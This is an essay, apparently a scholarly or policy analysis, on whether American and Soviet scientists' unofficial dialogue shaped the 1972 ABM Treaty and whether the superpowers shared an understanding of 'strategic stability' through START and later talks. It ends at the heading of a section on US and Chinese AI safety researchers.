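| Structure | Leaders reached the idea through their own experience or their military's analysis | Leaders held the opposite view until they met the experts' argument |
| Selection | Leaders settled on the policy first and looked for advisers afterwards | Leaders changed position after hearing the advice, at some political cost |
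| Bargaining | Each side's leverage accounts for the terms | The terms include limits that leverage and cost cannot explain |
| Comparison | Similar governments without such experts chose the same policy | Similar governments without such experts chose differently |

Private documents should count for more than speeches, since a negotiator may borrow the other side's vocabulary to win a point. If a government adopts an idea only once it has little to lose by doing so, interests explain the decision at least as well as persuasion does. Adler's case would be much stronger if Soviet officials had argued among themselves that defences were dangerous while they still expected to gain from building them.

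The two sides could also both be right about different parts of the same agreement. Weber's structural pressures might explain why the superpowers wanted some kind of limit, and Adler's experts might explain why they chose to limit defences. To refute this, a sceptic would have to show that the two governments would have limited missile defences even if nobody had told them that defences were dangerous. Adler's supporters would have to show that, without the experts, the governments would probably have limited something else or nothing.

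## Did the scientists' case against missile defence bring about the 1972 treaty?

The Soviet decision to limit missile defences is the hardest test of whether experts influenced both superpowers, because Soviet officials at first favoured them. In the early 1960s they regarded a working defence as an achievement, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet rockets could hit a fly in outer space. In May 1972 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that allowed each country only two missile defence sites.

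For the scientists' case to have brought about the 1972 treaty, four things must have happened: American scientists worked out the argument that missile defences are dangerous, Soviet scientists accepted it, they took it to their leaders, and those leaders acted differently because of it. Few dispute that the argument was American and that it predated the talks with Soviet scientists. The evidence gets weaker with each later step.

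### Ruina at Udaipur

In January 1964, at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, Jack Ruina told Soviet delegates that the United States and the Soviet Union should ban missile defences. Ruina was an MIT engineer who had directed the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to a well-known story, the Soviet delegates thought his proposal was a translation error.

The Soviet group also had a more substantial objection. Its head, Mikhail Millionshchikov, recalled in 1967 that they had not thought the proposal worth analysing because they assumed that nobody could ban defences without also dealing with offensive missiles. After the destruction of the Second World War, he said, they could not have put such an idea "to our own public let alone to ourselves".

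Two American scientists met Millionshchikov again later in 1964, after more informal talks, and thought he had become sympathetic. Von Hippel wrote in 1989 that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, helped persuade their government after the 1964 talks. Joseph Rotblat of Pugwash also credited the two men with shaping Soviet policy, according to the interviewer in Peace Magazine's *The impact of Pugwash*. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes a letter in which the Committee of Soviet Scientists recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defences would be futile and counterproductive.

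These accounts are less independent than they look. Rotblat ran Pugwash, and von Hippel worked with the committee for years. The committee wrote its letter after Reagan's Star Wars speech, when it wanted American scientists to speak out, so it had a reason to remind them of an argument they had once won. The first reference in von Hippel's article cites a footnote in a 1984 chapter by Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat who had worked on the treaty. The accounts also differ on whether the persuasion happened in 1964 or several years later.

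### The Moscow meeting of December 1967

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* is more useful than these recollections because it dates from the time. It is the confidential American account of a meeting in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967. The Americans included Ruina, Jerome Wiesner, George Rathjens and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. Their chairman, the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, began by regretting that the two groups had not kept in close contact for three years. His remark counts against any account in which frequent meetings after 1964 gradually changed Soviet minds.

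The Soviet side had moved some way since Udaipur. Its proposed agenda included "ways of reducing" missile defences and keeping them "thin", meaning too small to stop a large attack. But several of its members still rejected important parts of the American case. Anatoly Blagonravov asked the group to imagine an ideal screen in the atmosphere that would paralyse any attack, and said everybody would consider it a good thing. He accepted that defences might lead the other side to build more missiles, but thought engineers would keep improving the missiles' range and accuracy with or without defences.

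Rathjens had told Aleksandr Shchukin, a specialist in radio engineering, that the United States was developing multiple warheads in response to Soviet defences. Shchukin disagreed, and explained at length why improving a defence was perfectly moral at any level of armament. He also criticised the idea of a thin system. He said that one too weak to affect the balance between attack and defence was a "cobweb" that would protect nobody, and that if each country aimed its system at third parties, neither could be sure what the other's was for.

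Artsimovich, one of the two supposed converts, said little about missile defence at this meeting. When Doty asked whether defences would make small deterrent forces unreliable, Artsimovich replied that the Soviets did not distinguish between thin and thick systems, and that those who had introduced the distinction should perhaps have thought about it. He may have been franker elsewhere. At a Pugwash conference earlier in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist had argued for limiting missile defences despite the objections of a Soviet military official.

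Millionshchikov, the other supposed convert, was pleased mainly because the Americans were now willing to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, as Soviet delegates had wanted all along. In his paper for the meeting, Wiesner acknowledged that Americans had previously proposed a ban on defences alone, that the Soviets preferred to limit both kinds of weapon, and that "we agree that this is the practical problem". Persuasion therefore went in both directions, with the Soviet scientists coming to accept that defences were a proper subject for limits and the Americans giving up trying to deal with them separately.

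The meeting also suggests that Millionshchikov, who is supposed to have carried the argument to the Kremlin, had not yet done so almost four years after hearing it. He said it would be premature to put the Americans' questions to his government. If he recommended them to a leader, he would be examined like a student, and he did not want to be asked things he could not answer. He may have been hiding earlier conversations, since people who took no part in the discussion, some of them Soviet officials, were sitting at the back of the room.

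His colleague Aleksandr Vinogradov complained at the same meeting that not one Pugwash proposal had been implemented. Five years later Millionshchikov said such proposals had contributed to six treaties, including the partial test ban of 1963, which was already in force when Vinogradov spoke. Participants evidently had quite different ideas of what counted as influence.

### Getting the argument to the leadership

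Soviet scientists could reach people in power, which Evangelista attributes to the leaders' respect for them. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, gave the delegates lunch on the last day of the Moscow meeting. He later argued at an important meeting on Soviet missile forces that the country should concentrate on deterrence.

Some of those present in Moscow later dealt with the subject officially. Kissinger became President Nixon's national security adviser thirteen months later, and Shchukin joined the Soviet delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the treaty. By then both had heard the other side's reasoning directly and at length. Shchukin had argued for missile defence, however, so access to policymaking was not limited to its critics.

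There is firm testimony that scientists' advice on missile defence reached the Soviet government, but the advice it describes was about whether the weapons would work. In *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World* (1989), Velikhov described a Soviet programme of the late 1960s to destroy incoming warheads with lasers or particle beams. A warhead is compact and built to survive the heat of re-entry, so it is hard to find and to keep a beam on for long enough to damage it. Powerful beams also travel poorly through the atmosphere. Artsimovich led the opposition. At the insistence of Yuli Khariton, a senior nuclear weapons scientist, critics wrote an assessment and gave it to the government, which stopped the programme at around the time of the treaty.

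This supports half of what the Committee of Soviet Scientists later remembered, that defences would be futile. The other half, that they would be counterproductive, is the more distinctive American argument. A leader can accept the first claim without the second, because buying an interceptor that doesn't work wastes money but doesn't necessarily make war more likely.

The clearest example of a Soviet scientist putting the second argument to the leadership is Andrei Sakharov, who was outside Pugwash. In July 1967, while still designing nuclear weapons, he wrote a confidential letter urging the leadership to accept the American proposal that both countries give up missile defences. He argued that otherwise an arms race in the new technology would make nuclear war more likely. He asked permission to publish an article on the subject, but the party refused. Sakharov does not seem to have known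 that scientists in Pugwash might agree with him. The interviewer in Peace Magazine noticed that his memoirs give no sign that he knew.

Sakharov's letter supports Adler's account more than Evangelista's. It shows that a well-informed Soviet physicist could reach the American conclusion by thinking about the problem and following the American debate from a distance. Personal contact was therefore not the only way for the argument to reach Moscow, though it may have mattered more for scientists who were less independent than Sakharov or more suspicious of American motives.

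Soviet military thinking also changed during the 1960s. The political scientist David Holloway traces a shift from planning to strike first, if war seemed imminent, to making sure that Soviet forces could retaliate. A general who plans to strike first has little reason to worry that defences encourage a first strike, so this shift would have made the scientists' case easier to accept. But much of the push for it came from the military, so the scientists may have benefited from the change more than they caused it.

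### From Glassboro to the treaty

The Soviet government's public position changed quickly. In June 1967 Alexei Kosygin refused at Glassboro to discuss limits on missile defence alone. A year later the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that the Soviet Union was ready to discuss limiting both offensive and defensive missiles. The December meeting took place halfway between these two events, but the timing alone does not show that it caused the change.

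The scientists' comments on Vietnam make this less likely. They spent the whole second day of the meeting on the war, and Millionshchikov said he could not imagine an arms agreement while it continued. Six months later, his government agreed to talks even though the war was still going on. Either the scientists had been repeating an official line that was about to change, or the leadership was more flexible than they were. They do not appear to have been leading Soviet policy in either case.

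The American offer had also become easier to accept. Wiesner told the meeting that Washington was willing to hold official talks on both offensive and defensive weapons, which removed the objection that Soviet delegates had raised since 1964. Kosygin could therefore agree to negotiate in 1968 without admitting he had been wrong about defences in 1967.

The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until November 1969. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the United States proposed in April 1970 to limit each side to one or two missile defence bases, and the Soviet Union immediately accepted the principle of low limits. This quick acceptance is the best evidence that Soviet leaders had already changed their minds about missile defence.

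American scientists had helped bring about the proposal in another way, through their influence on Congress. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics could produce a far better defence than anything the Soviets had, and wanted twelve sites. But Congress, with encouragement from the scientists, had nearly stopped the programme in 1969. Laird and Packard concluded that they would not get twelve sites any time soon, so they supported a strict treaty that would limit the Soviets to whatever Congress would pay for. The scientists' influence on the treaty is easier to trace through the US Senate than through the Kremlin, and it affected Laird and Packard even though they did not accept the scientists' theory.

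In 1971, when it seemed that Congress might fund more sites to protect missile silos, the Pentagon asked for four American bases to one Soviet base. American negotiators later reduced this to two to one, while the Soviets insisted on equal numbers. According to the stability argument, defending missile silos is fairly harmless and defending cities is dangerous. Yet the Soviets objected to extra American bases in missile fields and kept their own interceptors around Moscow. Soviet leaders appear to have cared more about equality than about the stability argument. This does not prove that they rejected the argument, because the Moscow system was too small to stop a large attack.

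Nazarkin (2021), a former Soviet arms negotiator, notes that the two sides agreed only in May 1971 to concentrate on a permanent treaty on missile defences while working out some limits on offensive weapons. By then the governments had swapped positions. Moscow wanted to reach agreement on defences first, which its scientists had considered unthinkable in 1964, and Washington insisted on linking defences to offensive missiles. The scientists' argument might explain the Soviet reversal, but so might the chance to stop an American system while the Soviet missile build-up continued.

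### Other reasons to limit missile defences

The simplest alternative explanation is that Soviet leaders thought missile defences would not work. If all their technical advisers were pessimistic, the leaders gave up almost nothing by signing a treaty and could have done so without any view about stability. But if some advisers were still hopeful, as Evangelista argues, the leaders gave up something they might have wanted, and the scientists' warnings become a much better explanation.

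Velikhov's account gives him some support. In 1969, a year before Moscow accepted low limits, the accelerator designer Gersh Budker proposed putting particle-beam weapons in space, and Artsimovich and another physicist, Boris Konstantinov, had to argue against it within the Academy. So at least some Soviet scientists still believed in missile defence. But people may turn to particle beams because they have lost faith in ordinary interceptors, so the proposal is weak evidence of what Brezhnev expected from the system around Moscow. The two possibilities seem about equally likely.

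Cost was clearly a consideration, but a government can save money without a treaty by not building the system. A treaty helps when each government expects to have to match what the other builds. President Johnson was in this position in the mid-1960s. He was already paying for the Vietnam War and new social programmes, and he feared that conservatives would punish him if he limited missile defences without getting the same limits from Moscow.

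Soviet leaders had a stronger reason to want limits on both sides. They believed American technology was well ahead and wanted to stop the Americans from building a defence. This motive is hard to separate from the scientists' argument because the two overlap. Soviet generals could see without Pugwash's help that an American defence was bad for the Soviet Union. The scientists' less obvious point was that a *Soviet* defence could also be bad for the Soviet Union. Moscow could have signed the same treaty without accepting that point, by agreeing to limit its own defence only in exchange for limits on the American one.

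The record of the Moscow meeting supports Adler and Haas's point that rough equality in long-range missiles helps explain the timing. Doty said there that the United States had about 2,200 delivery vehicles and asked when the Soviet build-up would stop. Millionshchikov answered with general remarks about confidence between nations. A government still catching up would not have wanted to answer the question, and by 1970 it could do so without disadvantage. But equality in offensive missiles does not explain why the two governments agreed to permanent limits on defences and only temporary ones on offence.

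Brezhnev also wanted an agreement because it would improve relations with the United States and give him a success to show. This could have made him eager to sign something, but it does not explain why he would give up missile defence in particular, unless he already thought it was of little use or dangerous.

Finally, Soviet leaders also heard the stability argument from American officials, first from McNamara at Glassboro and later from the delegates at SALT. Evangelista's supporters can reply that a Soviet leader would be more likely to believe a Soviet scientist than an American defence secretary, and Kosygin's reaction at Glassboro supports this. Soviet scientists, in turn, might trust Americans they knew. But Doty told his hosts in 1967 that his group's views were close to the administration's and that it had good contacts in government. The scientific and official channels therefore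 carried much the same message, and historians cannot easily separate their effects.

The influence may also have run in both directions. In 1963 Artsimovich compared diplomacy to an antique chariot and told a Pugwash audience, "Our role is to remove obstacles from the path". Chen (2019), who quotes the remark, models cooperation among scientists and cooperation among states as reinforcing each other. In this model, scientists anticipate where governments might agree and supply information that helps them do so. If so, the scientists' meetings and the treaty would tend to occur together even if the meetings made only a modest difference.

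### Six claims about unofficial dialogue

Supporters of Track II diplomacy often cite this episode. They make six claims for such dialogues, and the episode supports some much better than others.

| Claim | Evidence from the missile defence case |
|---|---|
| Dialogues produce new policy ideas | None |
| They change what participants want governments to do | Strong |
| Participants would not have changed their views otherwise | Weak |
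| Participants take the ideas to their governments and affect policy | Weak |
| Dialogues share information and build relationships between the sides | None for sharing military information between governments, strong for building relationships |
| They lead to solutions that are good for both sides | Weak |

The first judgement is slightly too harsh. The Americans brought the case against missile defence with them to the dialogue, but Soviet delegates insisted for years on combining offensive and defensive limits, and the American scientists eventually adopted this position. The dialogue therefore helped shape the negotiations, though Washington might have reached the same position anyway.

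The evidence that participants changed their views is strong for a few individuals, and Soviet scientists had few other opportunities to question Americans about nuclear strategy. But in December 1967 Shchukin and Blagonravov were still defending positions that the Americans had been attacking since 1964. Sakharov's letter also makes it harder to argue that the others would never have changed their minds without these meetings.

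The scientists also formed real relationships. At the Moscow meeting, the two sides argued about Vietnam for a day but still agreed by the end on a list of questions to study next, beginning with whether they could find acceptable limits on missile defences. But there is no sign that the two governments used Pugwash to exchange information about their missile defence plans, or that trust between scientists made officials trust each other.

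The treaty probably did little to slow the arms race directly, because the Soviet Union went on adding warheads rapidly after 1972 and neither country had plans to build a defence against a full-scale attack in the next few years. Its larger benefit was that the two governments had reached their first agreement on strategic weapons, which made later talks easier. Given what scientists knew in the 1960s, when both countries were developing missile defences, asking for a treaty was still sensible.

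### The missing Soviet document

Soviet leaders had almost certainly heard the case against missile defence by 1970, whether from their own scientists or from the Americans, but nobody has shown that it changed their decision. This last step is the weakest part of the claim that the scientists' case led to the treaty. The leaders had several other reasons to accept limits, and some of these would have been enough if they already thought the technology was a failure.

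The document most likely to settle this is the paper Soviet leaders used when they approved their position on missile defence for SALT, and the advice attached to it. Ideally it would date from before April 1970, when the Americans proposed low limits, because after that Soviet officials had a reason to adopt American language. Evangelista's case would be very strong if Keldysh or Millionshchikov had written that a Soviet defence would provoke a larger American missile force, and the leaders had privately given this as their reason. It would be stronger still if minutes showed that the military had wanted a nationwide defence and lost the argument, because the advice would then have overcome opposition. It would be much weaker if the paper discussed only cost, poor performance and the need to stop the American programme.

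Historians have not published such a paper, and it may not be accessible. Notes of a conversation with Matthew Evangelista (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*) record that he had worked in the Soviet archives and found less there than one might hope. More recent research on Pugwash has concentrated on other questions. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) introduces a collection of studies on how the organisation worked in different countries and how scientists dealt with their governments, mainly in the early Cold War. That research helps to explain what a Soviet delegate could safely say at a meeting, but it does not show what Brezhnev's advisers told him about missile defence before he agreed to limit it.

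## Did the superpowers share an understanding or only a vocabulary?

Nobody has found a document showing whether Brezhnev believed the case against missile defence in the treaty he signed in 1972. But the two governments kept negotiating in similar terms for decades, and this longer record is more revealing than the 1972 decision alone.

Two rivals may sign the same sentence because they share a belief, for example that a nationwide missile defence would tempt somebody to strike first. They may also use the same words for different ends, with one government using "strategic stability" to mean mutual vulnerability and the other using it to mean the removal of its rival's best missiles. Or the terms may favour one side, and the weaker side signs because it needs an agreement.

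Public speeches would be much the same under any of these possibilities, so private papers and expensive decisions are better evidence. A government that believes a theory should apply it to its own weapons as well as its rival's, and should use it when no foreigner is listening. If it is only borrowing the words, it will probably drop them when they conflict with its own plans. If the terms serve one side, most of the concessions should come from the other, and the winner's officials should discuss their advantage in private papers.

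### Evidence that Soviet thinking changed

Soviet writers on missile defence quoted its American critics. This shows that they had read the critics, but they could have quoted them just to embarrass Washington. Andrei Kokoshin, the analyst who helped von Hippel draft part of his speech to Gorbachev, acknowledged that Soviet specialists had borrowed American ideas. His remark is better evidence of American influence, because national pride gave him a reason to claim that the ideas were their own.

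In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that stopped anyone from using them without a code from higher authority, and the Soviet Union later introduced similar controls. American officials had talked about the locks openly, partly in the hope that Moscow would copy them. A lock inside a secret weapon has no propaganda value, so the Soviet government must have wanted the control it provided. But the Communist Party had always worried about the loyalty of its military officers, and may have wanted the locks for that reason alone.

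*Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron, 2025) describes another expensive decision. In the late 1960s, researchers at two Soviet institutes warned that new American missiles could destroy Soviet ones in their silos. Yuri Mozzhorin, who headed one of them, recalled telling Brezhnev that only "the doctrine of a guaranteed retaliatory strike" would keep the peace. His side eventually won the argument, and from 1974 the Soviet Union put its next generation of missiles in much stronger silos.

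Mozzhorin's reasoning sounds like Wohlstetter's, and he used it in private to win a costly programme. But any general would want his own missiles to survive. Schelling's more unusual idea was that each side should also want the *other* side's missiles to survive, and Mozzhorin's recollection does not include that idea. A Soviet scientific committee ended work on a nationwide missile defence in October 1967 because it judged the project infeasible. That judgement does not show that the committee thought such a defence would be dangerous.

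The civilian strategists who became influential under Gorbachev came closest to sharing the American theory, and wrote about stability in terms that American arms controllers would have recognised. According to Cameron, experts in the Soviet foreign ministry also thought their own country's large, multi-warhead missiles in fixed silos were destabilising because they were increasingly vulnerable to a first strike. These experts supported concessions that would move Soviet warheads to submarines, bombers and mobile launchers. This is the best evidence of real convergence, because they were applying the theory to the backbone of the Soviet arsenal. But it comes from one ministry in the 1980s, not from the leadership that signed the ABM Treaty.

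### *Kontrol* and political arms control

"Arms control," the name of the American doctrine, did not translate well into Russian. American experts used it to mean managing a military competition, but the Russian word *kontrol* usually means checking or inspection. To a Soviet listener, "arms control" could therefore sound like a plan to inspect armaments without reducing them, which Soviet governments had long denounced as spying. In the 1970s, the two governments called their talks negotiations on the "limitation" of strategic arms, which avoided the problem.

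Experts can clear up a misunderstanding like this by agreeing on definitions, as American and Chinese specialists have since tried to do with a glossary of AI terms. Disagreements about the purpose of an agreement are harder to resolve. The political scientist Robin Ranger distinguished technical arms control from political arms control. Americans tended to see the danger in the weapons themselves, such as a missile that was both accurate and vulnerable, so they thought an agreement could reduce the danger even between enemies. Soviet leaders were more interested in what an agreement did for political relations, including American recognition of the Soviet Union as an equal. In Ranger's account, they pursued these political aims in the Americans' technical language, so the Americans could easily think the two sides agreed when they didn't.

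Some of the later evidence supports Ranger. Cameron found that Moscow did not present its positions in the 1970s as a search for strategic stability, and that its usual slogan until 1983 was "equality and equal security". Its insistence on equal numbers of missile defence bases in 1971 fits this slogan. But the contrast between political Soviets and technical Americans is overstated. Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, argues that American calculations of stability also depended on political assumptions, such as those about Soviet leaders' intentions and the uses of nuclear weapons. American experts treated these assumptions as facts because their colleagues shared them.

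Soviet military planning is another reason to doubt that the two sides shared a belief, because Soviet forces prepared to fight a nuclear war whatever the diplomats said about deterrence. But Soviet leaders could prepare for such a war and still dread it. During a command exercise in 1972, the year of the treaty, they heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85 percent of industrial capacity. When officers asked Brezhnev to push a button, he "trembled" and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. A general who was present described the exercise in an interview in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

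If Soviet war plans prove that Moscow never accepted mutual vulnerability, American war plans prove the same about Washington. The United States also built missiles to destroy Soviet missiles, and in the early 1990s General Colin Powell assured senators that the country could cover about the same targets after new cuts to its arsenal.

### How Washington's meaning of stability prevailed in START

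Cameron's study of the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) is the most detailed evidence that the superpowers shared the term "strategic stability" without sharing its meaning. The talks began in 1982 and led to a treaty in July 1991, whose preamble says that strengthening strategic stability is in the interests of both parties. Cameron concludes that the two sides had competing ideas of strategic stability and that the American one won, whereas many observers have taken the preamble as a sign that they had converged on a common idea.

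The dispute grew out of differences between the two arsenals. By 1980 the Soviet Union had about 75 percent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles and 20 percent on submarines. The United States had 24 percent on land and 50 percent on submarines, which are much harder to find. Both sides had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, so one missile could threaten several silos. A rule that singled out large land-based missiles as destabilising would therefore mainly affect the Soviet Union.

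The argument for such a rule was respectable. A missile with ten warheads in a fixed silo is both a powerful first-strike weapon and a tempting target, so its owner has a reason to launch it early. But accurate submarine missiles and cruise missiles could also threaten Soviet silos, so by the same theory they should have been limited too. American officials emphasised how well their new weapons would survive an attack and said much less about what these weapons could destroy.

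Reagan did not mention stability when he proposed the talks in November 1981. By the following spring, a large protest movement was demanding a freeze on nuclear weapons, and Congress was becoming reluctant to pay for new missiles. Alexander Haig, the Secretary of State, told Reagan that he needed a dramatic proposal that would put him "on the side of the Angels". In May 1982, Reagan proposed to cut missile warheads by at least a third to "enhance strategic stability". Brezhnev replied that the plan breached the stability Reagan claimed it would protect. Soviet leaders began using the term more often after Reagan announced his missile defence plan in 1983. By 1985, each side could defend its negotiating position in the name of stability.

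| Issue | American position in 1985 | Soviet position in 1985 | Treaty of 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence and space weapons | Separate from offensive cuts, no new limits | Linked to offensive cuts, new limits | Separate, no new limits |
| Heavy land-based missiles | Deeper cuts than for other weapons | No special cuts | Cut by half, from 308 to 154 |
| Long-range cruise missiles at sea | No limits | Ban | High ceiling outside the main limits, no verification |
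| Long-range cruise missiles on bombers | Allowed | Ban | Allowed, with generous counting rules |
| Mobile land-based missiles | Ban | Allowed | Allowed, with limits on numbers and movement |

Cameron scores three of these issues as American wins, one as a compromise that favoured the United States, and only the last as a Soviet win. The counting rules made the result more lopsided than it looked. The treaty nominally allowed each side 6,000 warheads, but it counted an American B-52 that could carry 20 cruise missiles as carrying 10, and a bomber without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead however many bombs it had. By a Soviet estimate, the United States could deploy more than 8,300 warheads and the Soviet Union about 7,400.

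Opening positions are an imperfect baseline, because a government that starts with extreme demands will seem to have lost more. The private documents are harder to dismiss. An internal Soviet paper complained that the American limits would destroy the structure of Soviet forces without affecting the American structure at all. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, more or less agreed when he told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

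Mobile missiles, which move around on trucks, are hard to destroy in a first strike, so their owner can wait in a crisis. By Schelling's reasoning, Americans should have welcomed Soviet mobile missiles. American officials admitted among themselves that the missiles were "potentially much more survivable", but objected that the United States had no effective way to target them, which was the same quality that made them stabilising.

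The Soviet position was closer to the theory that Schelling and Halperin had published in 1961. It called for limits on defences and on accurate new weapons, so that both sides would remain vulnerable to retaliation. This makes Adler's claim about diffusion look stronger, because Soviet diplomats were using an American theory against the American government. But the theory also suited Soviet interests, since Soviet missiles were the ones in danger. Using it did not get the Soviets the treaty they wanted.

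Gorbachev knew how uneven the bargain was, and complained that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds" compared with his own. He accepted it partly because he thought that small advantages meant nothing when either country could destroy the other, and partly because he needed to cut military spending. Towards the end he also needed Western money. The language of stability let him present the treaty as an agreement between equals. Cameron concludes that both governments used the term as "rhetorical window dressing", and that it did not significantly affect the outcome on its own.

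That conclusion is right about who won but goes a little too far. Cameron's evidence shows that Reagan had to talk about stability to keep Congress and the allies behind him. The term also helped to undermine the proposed ban on mobile missiles. The administration was planning mobile missiles of its own, which it defended as stabilising, and Paul Nitze warned Reagan that nobody would take the American position seriously unless he resolved the contradiction. American analysts also warned that Moscow was unlikely to accept a ban. In March 1988 Washington told Moscow that it might allow mobile missiles if the two sides could find an adequate way to verify them, though it did not formally withdraw the proposed ban while Reagan was in office.

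### Can governments share a practice without sharing a belief?

Adler can answer such evidence by saying that his claim is about understandings between governments, and does not require Soviet leaders to have privately adopted Schelling's ideas. If both sides negotiate about survivability, accept limits on defences and treat a breach as something to explain, they share a practice of arms control, even if their private reasons differ.

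The reply is reasonable, but it needs to be tested. Any agreement looks like a shared practice while it suits both sides, so the useful cases are those in which one government wanted to leave the agreement.

SALT II, the second treaty from the arms limitation talks, gives Adler some support. Carter and Brezhnev signed it in 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it. Nitze and other critics had already argued that it would undermine strategic stability by leaving the Soviet Union with too many large missiles. Reagan also opposed it. Yet both governments kept to most of its limits for several years without a legal duty to do so, until the United States deliberately exceeded one in November 1986. Reagan had a self-interested reason to observe the limits, since they also restrained Soviet programmes. Still, he found it easier to follow the terms of a treaty he disliked than to abandon them.

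Reagan's missile defence plan was a more direct challenge, because it contradicted the belief on which the ABM Treaty rested. He promised that defences would one day bring "a truly lasting stability". His officials then argued that the treaty's text allowed them to test certain new kinds of defence. The historian John Maurer notes in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the treaty was still in force when Reagan left office, but that the new technology was not ready for testing or deployment. Technical limits may therefore have restrained Reagan more than the treaty did.

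The dispute exposed a gap in the agreed vocabulary. The treaty restricted the testing of missile defence "components", and American officials could say they were only testing "subcomponents". According to *Languages of arms control*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the negotiators of 1972 had left this distinction unresolved, along with a question about the Russian translation. Yet both governments kept arguing about what the treaty allowed, which suggests that neither felt free to ignore it. The Soviet Union eventually admitted that its radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty, and tore the radar down. This is probably the best evidence for Adler's argument, since the Soviet government gave up an expensive radar because of a rule about where radars could be built.

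The American withdrawal in 2002 is the strongest evidence against him. Maurer traces it to a "creative misunderstanding" within Nixon's government. Officials who believed in stability thought they were banning a dangerous technology for good, while Laird and Packard at the Pentagon saw the limits as temporary. The Pentagon and its allies in the White House insisted on a clause that let either country leave if its "supreme interests" required it, though Soviet negotiators and the American believers in stability considered the clause unnecessary. By the late 1990s many American conservatives thought the technology was ready, and smaller hostile states were building missiles. President Clinton tried to amend the treaty, Russia refused, and President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave.

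So the American government never had a single understanding of the treaty for the Soviets to share. The practice lasted thirty years because several groups in Washington found it useful, and it ended when one of them no longer did. Adler is right that governments can keep to common terms without common beliefs. But such a practice is vulnerable when circumstances change, because a government that never believed defences were dangerous has no reason to regret building them.

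American and Russian officials still talked about strategic stability after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended in 2002, but they disagreed about what strengthened it. American officials generally held that missile defence did, while Russian officials insisted that it did the opposite. In July 2009 the two presidents signed a joint text that mentioned the relationship between offensive and defensive weapons. President Medvedev stressed this link at the press conference, but the American fact sheet left it out, as the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) noted. The New START treaty of 2010 set no limits on missile defence.

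### What a common vocabulary can still do

A shared vocabulary helps negotiators find out where they disagree. In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush, proposing that they set aside their "conceptual argument" about whether weapons in space would strengthen stability or weaken it. By then each side knew the other's view and knew that the other knew its own, so they could negotiate around the disagreement. Two governments without a common term for the problem would have had trouble stating it.

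Vague terms can also be useful. In the talks on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union at first wanted wording that would clearly forbid NATO's arrangements for training allied crews to deliver American weapons. It stopped pressing for this in late 1966, and looser language let both sides sign. Cameron's earlier essay, *What History Can Teach* (2020), describes this compromise as a way to manage a shared fear that many more countries would acquire the bomb. It argues that the superpowers' joint interest in preserving their dominance explains their arms control better than the search for stability does.

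The two governments could even share an understanding without writing it down. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and did not mention Berlin, but American and Soviet officials had linked the two subjects in their exchanges. West Germany would be less likely to seek nuclear weapons if Moscow left West Berlin alone, and West Berlin would be safer if West Germany stayed non-nuclear. The historian Marc Trachtenberg called this a "whole web of understandings". It affected what the two sides expected of each other more than many phrases in later preambles did.

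A common vocabulary also has drawbacks. Gallagher points out that all the nuclear agreements from around the end of the Cold War fitted Reagan's idea of stability better than Schelling's. Many American arms controllers who had opposed Reagan's reasoning welcomed the treaties without noticing the difference. She thinks later talks between the United States, Russia and China on "strategic stability" may have increased suspicion, because each country meant something different by the term and the discussions stayed too abstract to reveal the mismatch. She quotes Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst, who thought people could call almost any mix of nuclear forces "sufficiently stable or dangerously unbalanced" to suit current politics.

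### Why agreement among experts is not common knowledge between governments

Even if American and Soviet experts had agreed completely about what stability meant, each government would still have had to guess whether the other would act on that agreement. In the invented example of two governments deciding whether to build a missile defence, each should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will do the same.

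In a hypothetical case, American experts come home and report that their Soviet colleagues agree with them. Washington thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the Soviet experts meant what they said and, if they did, a 75 percent chance that Soviet leaders will follow their advice. If Moscow would otherwise build, the chance of Soviet restraint is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent. That is below two thirds, so Washington builds, even though every expert in both countries opposes it. Moscow may foresee this and become less willing to hold back.

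Further meetings could raise confidence in the Soviet experts, as von Hippel's day of talks in Moscow did for him. Meetings would do much less to raise the chance that Soviet leaders follow their experts, which depends on generals, budgets and the leader's position at home. In this example, even perfect confidence in the experts would raise the chance of restraint only to 75 percent. If Washington put the chance of leaders following them at 60 percent, that confidence would not be enough.

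Governments can give each other better evidence that they intend to comply by signing a text in public, accepting inspections and answering complaints. The ABM Treaty set up a standing commission in which each side could question the other's conduct. These procedures did not require trust. *Why U.S.-Russian arms control can succeed even in a climate of confrontation* (2020) argues that negotiations produced results only when the two sides were clear about each other's intentions, even if those intentions were hostile. Experts can help design the procedures and explain what would count as a violation, but only the governments can show each other that they intend to comply.

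## The case that American and Chinese AI safety researchers can play this role

Many researchers who study the risks of advanced AI believe they are well placed to help the American and Chinese governments reach agreements about it. They think the leaders of both countries understand too little about the risks to judge them without help, and that American and Chinese scientists already agree on much of what the leaders would need to know.

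### A danger without a precedent

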